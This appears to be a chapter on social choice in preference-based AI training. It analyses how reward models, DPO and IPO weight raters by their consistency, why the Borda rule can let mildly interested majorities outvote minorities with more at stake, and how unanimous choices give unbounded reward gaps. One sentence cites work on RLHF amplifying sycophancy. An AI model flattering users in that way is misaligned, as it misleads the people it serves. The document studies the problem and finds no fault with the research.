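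Philosophers have approached this distinction through Derek Parfit's case in which many people each contribute a little water for the thirsty. A single drop seems to make no difference to how much a thirsty person suffers. But if no drop ever makes a difference, and equal suffering is transitive, a pint cannot make a difference either. Since a pint does reduce suffering, at least some drops must reduce it by an amount too small to notice. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen a different argument, by Zach Barnett, against the claim that one drop cannot affect suffering. If they are right, a jnd is a limit on what people can detect in their feelings, and there is no obvious reason for that limit to be the same amount of feeling for everyone.

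*Reliability of choice* is how large the gap between two options must be before a person picks the same one with a given frequency. Pairwise comparisons provide only this information. Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem formally requires nothing else, because their semiorders describe preferences. But when they defend society's indifference to unnoticed differences, they assume that how reliably a person chooses is connected to how much something matters to that person.

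Ng needs the same connection, because his theorem is about preferences but he holds that happiness is what ultimately matters. He says the two can differ when people are misinformed, when they lack the willpower to get up from the television even though they know they would be happier doing something else, or when they choose for the sake of others. In his example of the last case, a soldier who could expect a fairly happy life volunteers for a mission that will certainly kill him. The soldier's choice might be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't show that dying is better for him. Ng would leave this concern for others out of the sum of welfare, because the sum already includes the other people's welfare and would otherwise count some of it twice.

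A rater comparing two chatbot responses may also be choosing on someone else's behalf. If she reliably prefers the gentler reply to a grieving user, her choices may reflect a clear view of what that user needs. Counting her just-noticeable differences would not measure how much either reply would help the user or how much the rater would gain.

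## Whose preferences count for more in pooled training

Edgeworth, Ng, and Argenziano and Gilboa argued that one person's just-noticeable difference (jnd) should count as much as another's. Developers who pool raters' comparisons have not argued for this, but their fitting procedure comes close to it when raters are only mildly decisive. As raters become more decisive, the procedure moves away from counting jnds equally and limits how much each rater can count. Pooled training can therefore favour a consistent rater over a hesitant one who cares just as much, and it can let a mildly interested majority outvote a minority with far more at stake. Both effects follow from the equation that the fitted scores must satisfy.

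### What a pooled score has to match

Suppose many raters compare responses A and B. Rater i has a utility gap dᵢ, which is positive if she prefers A, and a noise scale sᵢ. She picks A with probability σ(dᵢ/sᵢ), where σ is now the logistic curve, not a standard deviation. The *pooled win rate*, P, is the average of these probabilities across raters.

The reward model has only one reward gap to fit, R = r(A) − r(B). Its average logistic loss is

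L(R) = −P · log σ(R) − (1 − P) · log(1 − σ(R))

The slope of this loss is σ(R) − P, so the loss is lowest when

σ(R) = P = average of σ(dᵢ/sᵢ)

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons predicts the average win rate. If raters pick A 63% of the time overall, the reward gap is 0.53, regardless of which raters picked A. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences between raters, makes this point about the standard objective. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that pooling estimates the output of a rule for combining people's preferences, rather than a neutral "human preference". The rule depends on the loss function and on which comparisons the developer collected.

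With three or more responses, a single set of scores usually can't match the win rate of every pair. In an example from Dong and colleagues, A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. This can happen even if every rater has a consistent ranking, for example when three equally large groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. To fit all three win rates, the reward gaps A − B, B − C and C − A would have to add up to 3 · log 2, but they add up to zero for any set of scores.

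In the best fit, each response's predicted win rate has to equal its actual win rate only on average over the responses it competes with. In the circle, every response wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. They would still get the same score if one group cared a great deal and the other two hardly at all, as long as each group made the same choices.

### Small gaps and Edgeworth's rule

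Near the middle, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so σ(x) is about 1/2 + x/4. If we use this approximation on both sides of the fitting condition, the halves and quarters cancel, leaving

R ≈ average of dᵢ/sᵢ

The same argument works for any number of responses. Apart from a constant, the score of each response is approximately the average of uᵢ/sᵢ, where uᵢ is rater i's utility for it. The procedure divides everyone's utility by her own noise and then adds up the results. This is Edgeworth's rule, and the weights are the ones in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem, which are inversely proportional to each person's jnd. But it comes from the shape of a curve near its midpoint, and nobody had to accept an ethical principle to get it. (A normal link function would give the same weights, because it is also nearly straight in the middle.)

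The straight line is a good approximation for raters who waver a lot. At a decisiveness of 0.5, it predicts that a rater picks her preferred response 62.5% of the time, and the true figure is 62.2%. At 1, the figures are 75% and 73%. At 2, they are 100% and 88%.

Without the approximation, a rater with decisiveness d/s moves the pooled win rate away from 50% in proportion to

σ(d/s) − 1/2

This is her influence on the comparison. It rises with d/s but never exceeds 1/2, which amounts to one full vote. The curve's flattening at large gaps is called *saturation*.

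### One consistent rater against several hesitant ones

Hana thinks a chatbot should be blunt with a grieving user, and Lev thinks it should be gentle. They care equally, so each has a utility gap of d, in opposite directions. Hana's noise scale is 0.5 and Lev's is 2, perhaps because he is reading in his second language at the end of a long shift. The table shows the effect of training one reward model on both their choices. The last column gives the number of raters like Lev needed to offset Hana.

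| Gap d | Hana picks blunt | Lev picks gentle | Pooled win rate for blunt | Levs per Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 51.2% | 51.9% | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 3.11 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 62.5% | 2.09 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 53.8% | 1.18 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 1.01 |

If we added up utilities on the common scale, one Lev would offset one Hana in every row. If we counted just-noticeable differences instead, it would take four Levs, because Hana's noise is a quarter of Lev's. In pooled training, the number of Levs needed starts very close to four and falls towards one as the gap grows.

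At d = 1, the blunt reply gets the higher score even if people like Lev outnumber Hana three to one, with a pooled win rate of 50.3%. Each of the three loses exactly as much from the blunt reply as Hana gains, so the total loss is three times the gain. The blunt reply still scores higher because Hana picks the response she prefers more reliably than the others pick theirs.

The effect on the score is greatest at moderate gaps, and the pooled win rate for the blunt reply peaks at about 64% when d is around 1.4. When the gap is very small, both raters are close to guessing, and when it is very large, even Lev rarely slips, so the comparison becomes an ordinary vote.

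Some methods deliberately give consistent raters extra weight. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), for example, describes models that estimate a separate reliability for each rater. Standard training also favours Hana, although nobody has estimated her reliability and she and Lev simply want different things.

### A minority with more at stake

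Saturation protects Lev when the stakes are high, but it hurts people whose stakes are higher than everyone else's. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), everyone has the same noise scale, 1. Seventy percent of raters prefer A to B by 1, and the other 30% prefer B to A by a larger amount, say 9.

Among 100 raters, A brings a total gain of 70 and a total loss of 270. The pooled win rate for A is

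0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.01% = 51.2%

so A gets the higher score. Each member of the majority has an influence of 0.231, and each member of the minority has an influence of almost exactly 0.5, the maximum. The majority wins by 70 × 0.231 = 16.2 to 30 × 0.5 = 15. If the minority's gap were 900 instead of 9, the result would be the same. To win, the minority would have to make up about 32% of the raters, however much its members cared.

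Counting just-noticeable differences would have favoured B here, because everyone's noise is equal, which makes the total count proportional to total utility. So a developer can't defend this outcome by appealing to Edgeworth.

The reward gap in this example is only 0.047, but Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can magnify small gaps. If the parameter that sets the strength of optimisation is 20, a gap of 0.047 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.6.

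*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of the customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, the chatbot learns to leave the information out. This saves the majority a minor inconvenience but deprives the others of information they may need to afford college.

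Siththaranjan and colleagues model users as choosing without noise, so each user has exactly one vote, however strong their preferences. They don't conclude that people with extreme preferences should always get more weight, and warn that catering to them "could be quite dangerous". This is a fair argument for capping each user's influence, since a rater with extreme views on semicolons shouldn't outweigh a thousand others. But the cap applies equally to a student who needs a grant, because the two raters' choices look the same.

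Saturation also helps responses that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries, all with a noise scale of 1. One group gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another reverses the values for long and short. The third mildly prefers medium summaries, giving them 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either alternative, so they get the highest score. In each comparison, two of the three groups mildly favour the medium summary, and the other group's strong preference counts for too little to offset them.

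Shirali and colleagues also show that scaling every rater's noise by the same factor can reverse a ranking. Half the raters give three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best for the group as a whole. With a noise scale of 1, the first response ranks above the second, winning 53.6% of its comparisons with the other two responses while the second wins 51.1%. With a noise scale of 2, the second ranks above the first, by 53.4% to 52.0%.

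Under just-noticeable-difference (jnd) counting, doubling everyone's noise would halve every term in the sum and leave the ranking unchanged. In pooled training, extra noise can change the ranking because it moves raters back to the straighter part of the curve, where large gaps still count for more than small ones. In this case, the right response would have ranked first if the raters had been less consistent.

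### The Borda theorem

Pooled training follows a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that each voter rank the candidates and give each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The equivalent for a reward model is the *Borda score* of a response, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

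Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit gives one response a higher score than another exactly when it has the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. By the fitting condition, the Borda score of a response A satisfies

Borda(A) = average over Z of σ(r(A) − r(Z))

where Z is a response drawn from the same pool. The right-hand side rises with r(A), and the pool is the same for every response. A higher score must therefore go with a higher Borda score, and the other way round. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition itself back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

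The theorem concerns the order of the scores and assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both responses in each pair independently from the same pool, and can give each response any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so it can't adjust each score separately. Aouad and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, the fit matches average win rates weighted by the differences in each feature. A real model's ranking may therefore differ from the Borda ranking, but the model still matches averages that don't show who chose what.

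*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each person compares each pair of colours once and always chooses the one they rank higher.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
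|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although most people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these fifteen choices puts red 0.31 above blue, which predicts that people will choose red over blue 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. The error arises because red has a single score, which must also account for the fact that everyone chose red over green.

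If nobody had offered green, blue would have won by three votes to two. This resembles Sen's objection to counting levels, in which adding cocoa to a café's menu doubled the apparent gap between tea and coffee. The connection is clearer in a formula from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a rater who chooses without noise adds to each response's Borda score the fraction of the pool that she likes less. Her preference for one response over another therefore counts for more if the pool contains many responses she would rank between them. Since such raters have no noise to serve as the unit, their unit depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

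The mix of responses in the pool can change which one ranks first, even when raters are noisy. In the example with average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4, Shirali and colleagues let the third response make up 2% of the pool and split the rest equally between the other two. The second response ranked first, but when they raised the third response's share to 4%, the first response overtook it, although nobody's utilities or noise had changed.

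A rater who understands the rule can also exploit it. At d = 1, Lev has an influence of 0.122. If he picked the gentler reply every time, his influence would rise to 0.5, about four times as high. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

This doesn't mean that pooled rankings are usually wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled fit ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and equally spread out for each response. This condition is much like Thurstone's Case V, except that the spread comes from disagreement between people as well as from one person's wavering. It may roughly hold when raters compare ordinary answers to a cooking question. The Pell Grant example violates it because people disagree far more about the value of the grant information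 than about the value of whatever would replace it.

### The same win rates with different totals

A different loss function might avoid the Borda rule, but no loss function can recover total utility from pooled win rates alone. Two imaginary towns, where everyone has a noise scale of 1, show why.

In Northtown, 25 people out of 100 pick A over B 95% of the time, and the other 75 pick B over A 65% of the time. The pooled win rate for A is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 35%, which is exactly 50%. In the logit model, these choice rates correspond to utility gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. Choosing A over B gives the 25 people who prefer it a total gain of 73.6 and the other 75 a total loss of 46.4, so A has the higher total utility by about 27.

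Southtown is the same, except that 25 people strongly prefer B and 75 weakly prefer A. The pooled win rate is again 50%, but now B is better by about 27. If each person makes one comparison and the developer doesn't record who made it, the data from both towns look like tosses of a fair coin. Any method the developer uses has to treat the two towns alike, so it can't choose the better response in both.

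Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, every deterministic method fails to rank responses by average utility for some population. Their proof assumes that raters choose without noise. Noisy choices reveal something about the size of a rater's utility gap, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this doesn't help enough. In their construction, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one option and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that option and a tiny utility from each of the others. The group sizes are set so that every pair of options splits the population evenly. The minority's option then has a much higher average utility than the rest, but the win rates don't show which option it is. Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to bound how much average utility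 a training method can lose.

Recording who made each choice would help to tell the towns apart. If every resident of Northtown judged the pair many times, the developer would see 25 people who nearly always pick A and 75 who often change their minds. But inferring how much each person gains from these choices requires assuming that everyone's noise is equal. Suppose the 25 decisive people have a noise scale of 0.1 and a gap of 0.294. They would make exactly the same choices, but their total gain would be 7.4 instead of 73.6, and B would be the better response for Northtown. So the developer needs to know both who made each choice and how large each person's unit is, and better record-keeping supplies only the first.

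Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated the utility of each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer had the highest Borda score, although it ranked second or third in every group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

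The example shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic figures. But the utilities are estimated from how often people in each group gave each answer, so each group's utilities are measured in units of the disagreement within that group. If Republicans agree with each other more than Democrats do, their estimated utilities will be larger. The "average utility" therefore doesn't measure how much each group cared, and neither does the Borda score.

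### Does pooling favour confident raters or discount them?

Aouad and colleagues conclude that pooling increases the influence of uncertain users and reduces that of confident ones. This seems like the opposite of what happened to Hana and Lev because the two results use different standards of comparison.

In their model, each response has a list of features, such as length or warmth, and each user has a vector β that gives the weight she puts on each feature. When two responses differ by X, her utility gap is the weighted sum X·β. Suppose the differences X follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their Proposition 1 then states that the pooled fit points in the same direction as

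average over users of w(β) · β, where w(β) = average over X of σ′(X·β)

and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. If a user picks a response with probability p, the slope at that point is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of her choice. It is 0.25 when she is guessing and 0.0475 when she picks the same response 95% of the time. A confident user therefore gets a smaller weight w.

Aouad and colleagues compare this with the plain average of β, which they treat as the average utility of the population. But they fix everyone's noise scale at 1. If people's noise differs, each person's β is their true weights divided by their noise scale, so this average already follows Edgeworth's rule.

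At d = 1, the benchmark counts Hana four times as much as Lev, pooled training counts her 3.11 times as much, and total utility counts them equally. Pooling therefore discounts Hana relative to the benchmark but favours her relative to how much she cares. Aouad and colleagues come close to noticing the ambiguity when they describe users with very consistent choices as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". If Hana is only better informed about her own preferences, the benchmark already gives her too much weight, and the discount removes some of the excess. If she cares four times as much as Lev, the benchmark is right and the discount is unfair to her.

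A very decisive user's contribution, w(β) · β, approaches a fixed nonzero vector as β gets longer. Their paper is wrong to claim that it shrinks to zero and that pooling therefore ignores the people who are surest of what they want. The slope σ′ is large only when X·β is within a few units of zero. Doubling the length of β doubles the typical size of X·β, so only about half as many comparisons fall in that range. The weight w(β) therefore falls in proportion to 1/‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the length of β, and multiplying by β cancels this decrease. If the features are independent and each have variance 1, the limiting vector has length 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

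| Length of β | Weight w | Length of contribution w · β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

The contribution rises all the way down the table, though it soon hardly changes. The first two rows could describe two users whose true weights have a length of 1 and whose noise scales are 2 and 0.5, like Lev's and Hana's. The consistent one has about 2.6 times the influence of the other, which is again more than one and less than four. (It is lower than 3.11 because this figure covers comparisons of many different sizes, including large ones where saturation is stronger.)

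The example of the 70% majority and the 30% minority also shows that pooling takes decisive people into account. If the minority had no influence, A would win 73% of the time, the rate at which the majority picks it. Instead, A wins 51% of the time. Each minority member has more than twice the influence of a majority member, but would need nine times a majority member's influence for the score to reflect total utility.

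The rest of the argument still holds after the correction. As a user becomes more decisive, her contribution to the benchmark grows without limit, but her contribution to the pooled fit is bounded. Her influence therefore shrinks to zero as a *fraction* of what the benchmark would give her, so the pooled fit can still point in the wrong direction.

They also measured the effect in a simulation. They gave GPT-4o-mini survey responses from 200 real people and asked it for the probability that each person would prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a β to each simulated person and trained a pooled model on choices drawn from these fitted preferences. The standard fit disagreed with the average β about which answer was better in roughly 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for their proposed alternative loss function. When they multiplied the variance of people's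 tastes by 12, the standard fit disagreed in 18% of pairs.

Some of that error must come from the limited number of choices, but the alternative did better with the same data, so the standard loss is at least partly responsible. The 12% is how far pooled training is from a rule that counts everyone in noise units. Its distance from total utility could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the simulated people with the most consistent choices are also the ones who care most.

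## Unanimous choices and reward gaps without limit

In the earlier examples, people sometimes picked the less popular response, and how often they did so determined the reward gap. If nobody ever picks it, no finite gap fits the data under the Bradley–Terry model. The gap that matches a win rate of P is log(P/(1 − P)), which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. At 100%, the formula divides by zero. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state more generally that the best prediction under the logistic loss is the log-odds of the choice, which they treat as infinite when one response always wins.

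When every comparison of a pair favors the same option, a reward gap of R gives a loss of log(1 + exp(−R)), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits slightly better, but training never makes the gap infinite, so its final size depends on what stops it from growing.

The size of the reward gap affects the finished chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives one kind of answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores that answer above all the others. With an optimisation strength of 1, training raises the answer's share to about 13% if the gap is 5 and to 96% if it is 10. Yet with either gap, the reward model predicts that raters will pick the answer more than 99% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that as optimisation gets stronger, a few rare responses with extreme scores can change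 whether training makes a bad behaviour more or less common.

### When a finite best fit exists

The gap between two responses can be finite even when one always beats the other, because comparisons with other responses can limit it. If A always beats C, but C sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats A, all three get finite scores. Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 found the exact condition, which *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) restates: however we split the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in the first group must have beaten some response in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent test. If we draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, there is a unique finite best fit, up to a constant, exactly when we can follow the arrows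 from any response to any other.

These comparisons among four responses fail the test:

| Comparison | Wins | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | no finite value |
| C against D | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |

Arrows lead from A and B to C and D, but none lead back, so raising the scores of A and B together always improves the fit. If C wins a sixth comparison with B, that single choice, which might be a misclick, adds an arrow back and reduces the gap from infinity to log 5, or 1.61.

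Decisive raters seldom pick the worse response. At a decisiveness (d/s) of 5, a rater does so about once in 149 comparisons. The usual training data fail the test however decisive the rater is. If each prompt has two responses and one rater compares them once, a single arrow connects them and no path leads back. A model that could give every response its own score would make every gap in such a dataset infinite.

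One remedy is to adjust the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a change to the win counts that always makes the best fit finite and unique. A simple version would add a small number to both sides of a record. Adding 0.5 to both sides of the 5–0 record gives a gap of 2.4, adding 0.1 gives 3.9, and adding 0.01 gives 6.2. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so the differences in the gap come entirely from the number the statistician chose to add.

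### Why a record can be perfect

A response might win every comparison because it is much better, or because it is slightly better in a way that everybody notices. It might also win every comparison because only one person has judged the pair.

| Comparison | Utility gap d | Noise scale s | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose of a medicine against a lethal dose | 8 | 1 | 99.97% |
| Clean text against the same text with a typo | 0.08 | 0.01 | 99.97% |
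| Two similar pancake recipes | 0.08 | 1 | 52% |

If one person judges each pair once, all three records are 1–0. Ten judgements per pair would almost certainly distinguish the recipes from the other two, because the recipes have only a 0.2% chance of a unanimous result. But the medicine and the typo would each produce a 10–0 record 99.7% of the time. More judgements of the same pairs couldn't distinguish these two, because both pairs are equally decisive.

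Without noise, any positive utility gap gives a win rate of 100%, so choices show which response is better but not by how much. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the same point about the limit in which choices become deterministic.

Comparisons with other responses may help limit the reward gap. If raters often choose a helpful answer with a typo over a clean but slightly less helpful one, the typo can't matter very much. If they never choose the lethal dose over anything, its gap still has no upper limit. But the dataset has to contain those comparisons, and combining them requires assuming that the noise unit means the same thing in all of them.

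### How training sets the gap instead

Developers often penalise large scores, a form of *regularisation*. Suppose the penalty on a gap of R is λR²/2. For a single pair in which every comparison favoured the same response, the best gap is 1.6 if λ is 0.1, 3.4 if λ is 0.01, and 5.2 if λ is 0.001. The medicine and the typo get the same gap for each λ.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. If training starts from a gap of zero and adjusts it directly with a step size of 0.1, the gap is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. Win rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% would have produced the same gaps, but here their size depends on the length of training instead of the raters' noise.

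A real reward model uses the same parameters for many pairs, which also limits the gap. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs once each, and only one response in each pair cites a source. The response with the source wins 80 times. If the model's reward depends only on whether a response cites a source, the fitted gap will be log 4, or about 1.39. A more flexible model could fit each pair separately and push every gap towards infinity. The gap therefore depends on which pairs the model treats as alike.

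Shared parameters can even reverse a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can happen for a broad family of losses when the score is a weighted sum of known features. For example, suppose everyone compares responses of 100, 200 and 1,000 words, and prefers the longest, then the shortest, then the middle one. A model whose only feature is length fits these choices best by adding about 0.39 points per 100 words. It then scores the 200-word response above the 100-word one, although every rater prefers the shorter one.

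### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats τ · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) as the score of response A, where π(A) is the probability that the chatbot gives A, π_ref(A) is the same probability for the reference model it started from, and τ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from that model. Training minimises the usual logistic loss on these scores.

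Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this penalty loses its force as preferences become deterministic. For any scores r, the chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ)

If A beats B at a rate of P, the Bradley–Terry gap is log(P/(1 − P)). Substituting it gives

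π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · (P/(1 − P))^(1/τ)

A stronger penalty (a larger τ) normally keeps the last factor close to 1. But if P is 1, the factor is infinite for every τ, so the chatbot never gives B.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chatbot's average win rate minus the same kind of penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the reward for a unanimous preference is finite. For each recorded choice, the training target is a fixed rise of 1/(2τ) in the log-odds of the chosen response over the other, compared with the reference model. The loss is the squared distance from this target.

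The table shows how often each method gives A when the reference model gives A and B equally often. A given τ differs in strength between the two methods, so the comparison that matters is down each column.

| Win rate of A | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 56% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 67% | 62% | 51% |
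| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

DPO's penalty still works quite well at 99.9%, but small datasets contain many perfect records even when the underlying preferences are mild. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour A about half the time. A single judgement always gives a perfect record, and it favours the wrong response one time in five.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think standard RLHF works better than DPO on unanimous choices because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the data fully. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although a developer can still stop training early.

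They tested this on three responses, with one label per pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C, so the preferences contained no cycle. If C had beaten A instead, the preferences would have formed a cycle, and the best fit would have given all three responses the same score. DPO put all its probability on A at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. DPO also drove the probability of any response that had never won to zero. They expect such responses to be common when a dataset is small and the number of possible responses is huge.

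Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. One of four responses beat each of the others 75% of the time, and IPO favoured it at τ = 0.1. DPO instead favoured a response that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, an exact fit ranks responses by Borda score, their average win rate against the others. The first response scores 75% and the second 50%, so an exact fit would favour the first. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain DPO's result.

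These were toy problems, and later tests on language models were less favourable to IPO. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained with either DPO or IPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness got much worse at commonsense and mathematics questions. Models trained by a method with a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model kept their performance. Limiting the target for each pair, as IPO does, didn't stop the models from getting worse at unrelated tasks.

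IPO doesn't recover strength of preference either. The lethal dose and the typo both lose every comparison, so IPO has the same target for both. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO optimises the Borda score directly and that, without a penalty, it chooses the same responses as DPO and RLHF. IPO's objective uses a win rate averaged over the responses the developer samples (*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, 2026), so its result also depends on which responses those are.

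### Changing the labels before training

A developer can also prevent infinite gaps with *label smoothing*, which treats every recorded choice as if the rater had picked the chosen response with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The log-odds formula then gives a unanimous pair a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 if ε is 0.1 and 4.6 if ε is 0.01.

In effect, the developer has added noise of a known size, and this noise helps set the unit. Smoothing also shrinks smaller gaps, but by less. The gap for a unanimous preference is 2.6 times the gap for a 75% preference when ε is 0.1, and 4.3 times when ε is 0.01. The raters' choices provide no basis for choosing between these ratios.

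In majority voting, several raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the disagreement as noise. A 51–49 split and a 100–0 split therefore produce the same label, even when the raters disagree because they want different things.

The number of raters per comparison affects the reward gap, even when each rater's preferences and noise stay the same. Suppose every rater independently picks A over B 60% of the time. With one rater per comparison, the gap is 0.41. If a panel of five decides each comparison by majority vote, A wins 68% of the time and the gap is 0.77. With panels of 101, A wins about 98% of the time and the gap is about 3.9.

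Majority labels also replace the Borda rule with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a pairwise majority vote. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, red had the highest Borda score. But blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so blue comes first under majority labels. Since blue now never loses and green never wins, the data fail the Zermelo–Ford condition.

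Having large panels vote on each pair can be much worse for minorities than ordinary pooling. In the earlier example, where a 70% majority outvoted a minority with more at stake, pooling produced a reward gap of only 0.047. With large panels, the majority's choice wins nearly every time, and its reward gap has no natural limit.

### Distortion: how much utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the logit model with the same noise scale s (they write 1/s as β), and that comparisons are unlimited. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve, divided by the average utility of the chatbot the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing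 is lost, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (1/(2s)) · (1 + exp(−1/s)) / (1 − exp(−1/s))

When s is small, D is close to 1/(2s). *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, much as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves, and does so without fitting scores. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a version of IPO that collects comparisons during training is equivalent to one method of this kind.

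Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at most D² when there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the reference model. For small s, the distortion is at least about 1/s, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

| Choice rate at the largest possible gap | Noise scale s | Nash learning (D) | Upper bound for standard training (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
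| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 3.46 | 12.0 |
| over 99.99% | 0.10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters can lead to a worse result because the win rate saturates. Suppose s is 0.1. Someone with a utility gap of 1 moves the win rate by almost 0.5, the most anyone can, and someone with a gap of 0.01 moves it by 0.025. Twenty people with the small gap therefore balance one person with the large gap, although their gaps add up to only 0.2. If s is 1, it takes about 92 people with the small gap, and their gaps add up to about 0.92, close to the other person's 1.

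With no noise, 51% of people who prefer A by 0.001 outvote 49% who prefer B by 1, although B produces about 960 times as much utility. We could make the ratio as large as we like by shrinking the majority's gap.

The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. Because the logistic curve flattens, a straight line touching it at zero lies above it for positive gaps, and a line from zero to the largest gap lies below it. Gölz and colleagues use these lines to show that

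win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ (1/s) · (L · average utility of x − ℓ · average utility of y)

where L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope up to the largest possible gap. Let x be the Nash mix and y the best possible mix. The Nash mix wins at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The best average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash mix's average utility, and L/ℓ is D. As s falls, the curve flattens sooner and ℓ shrinks while L stays the same.

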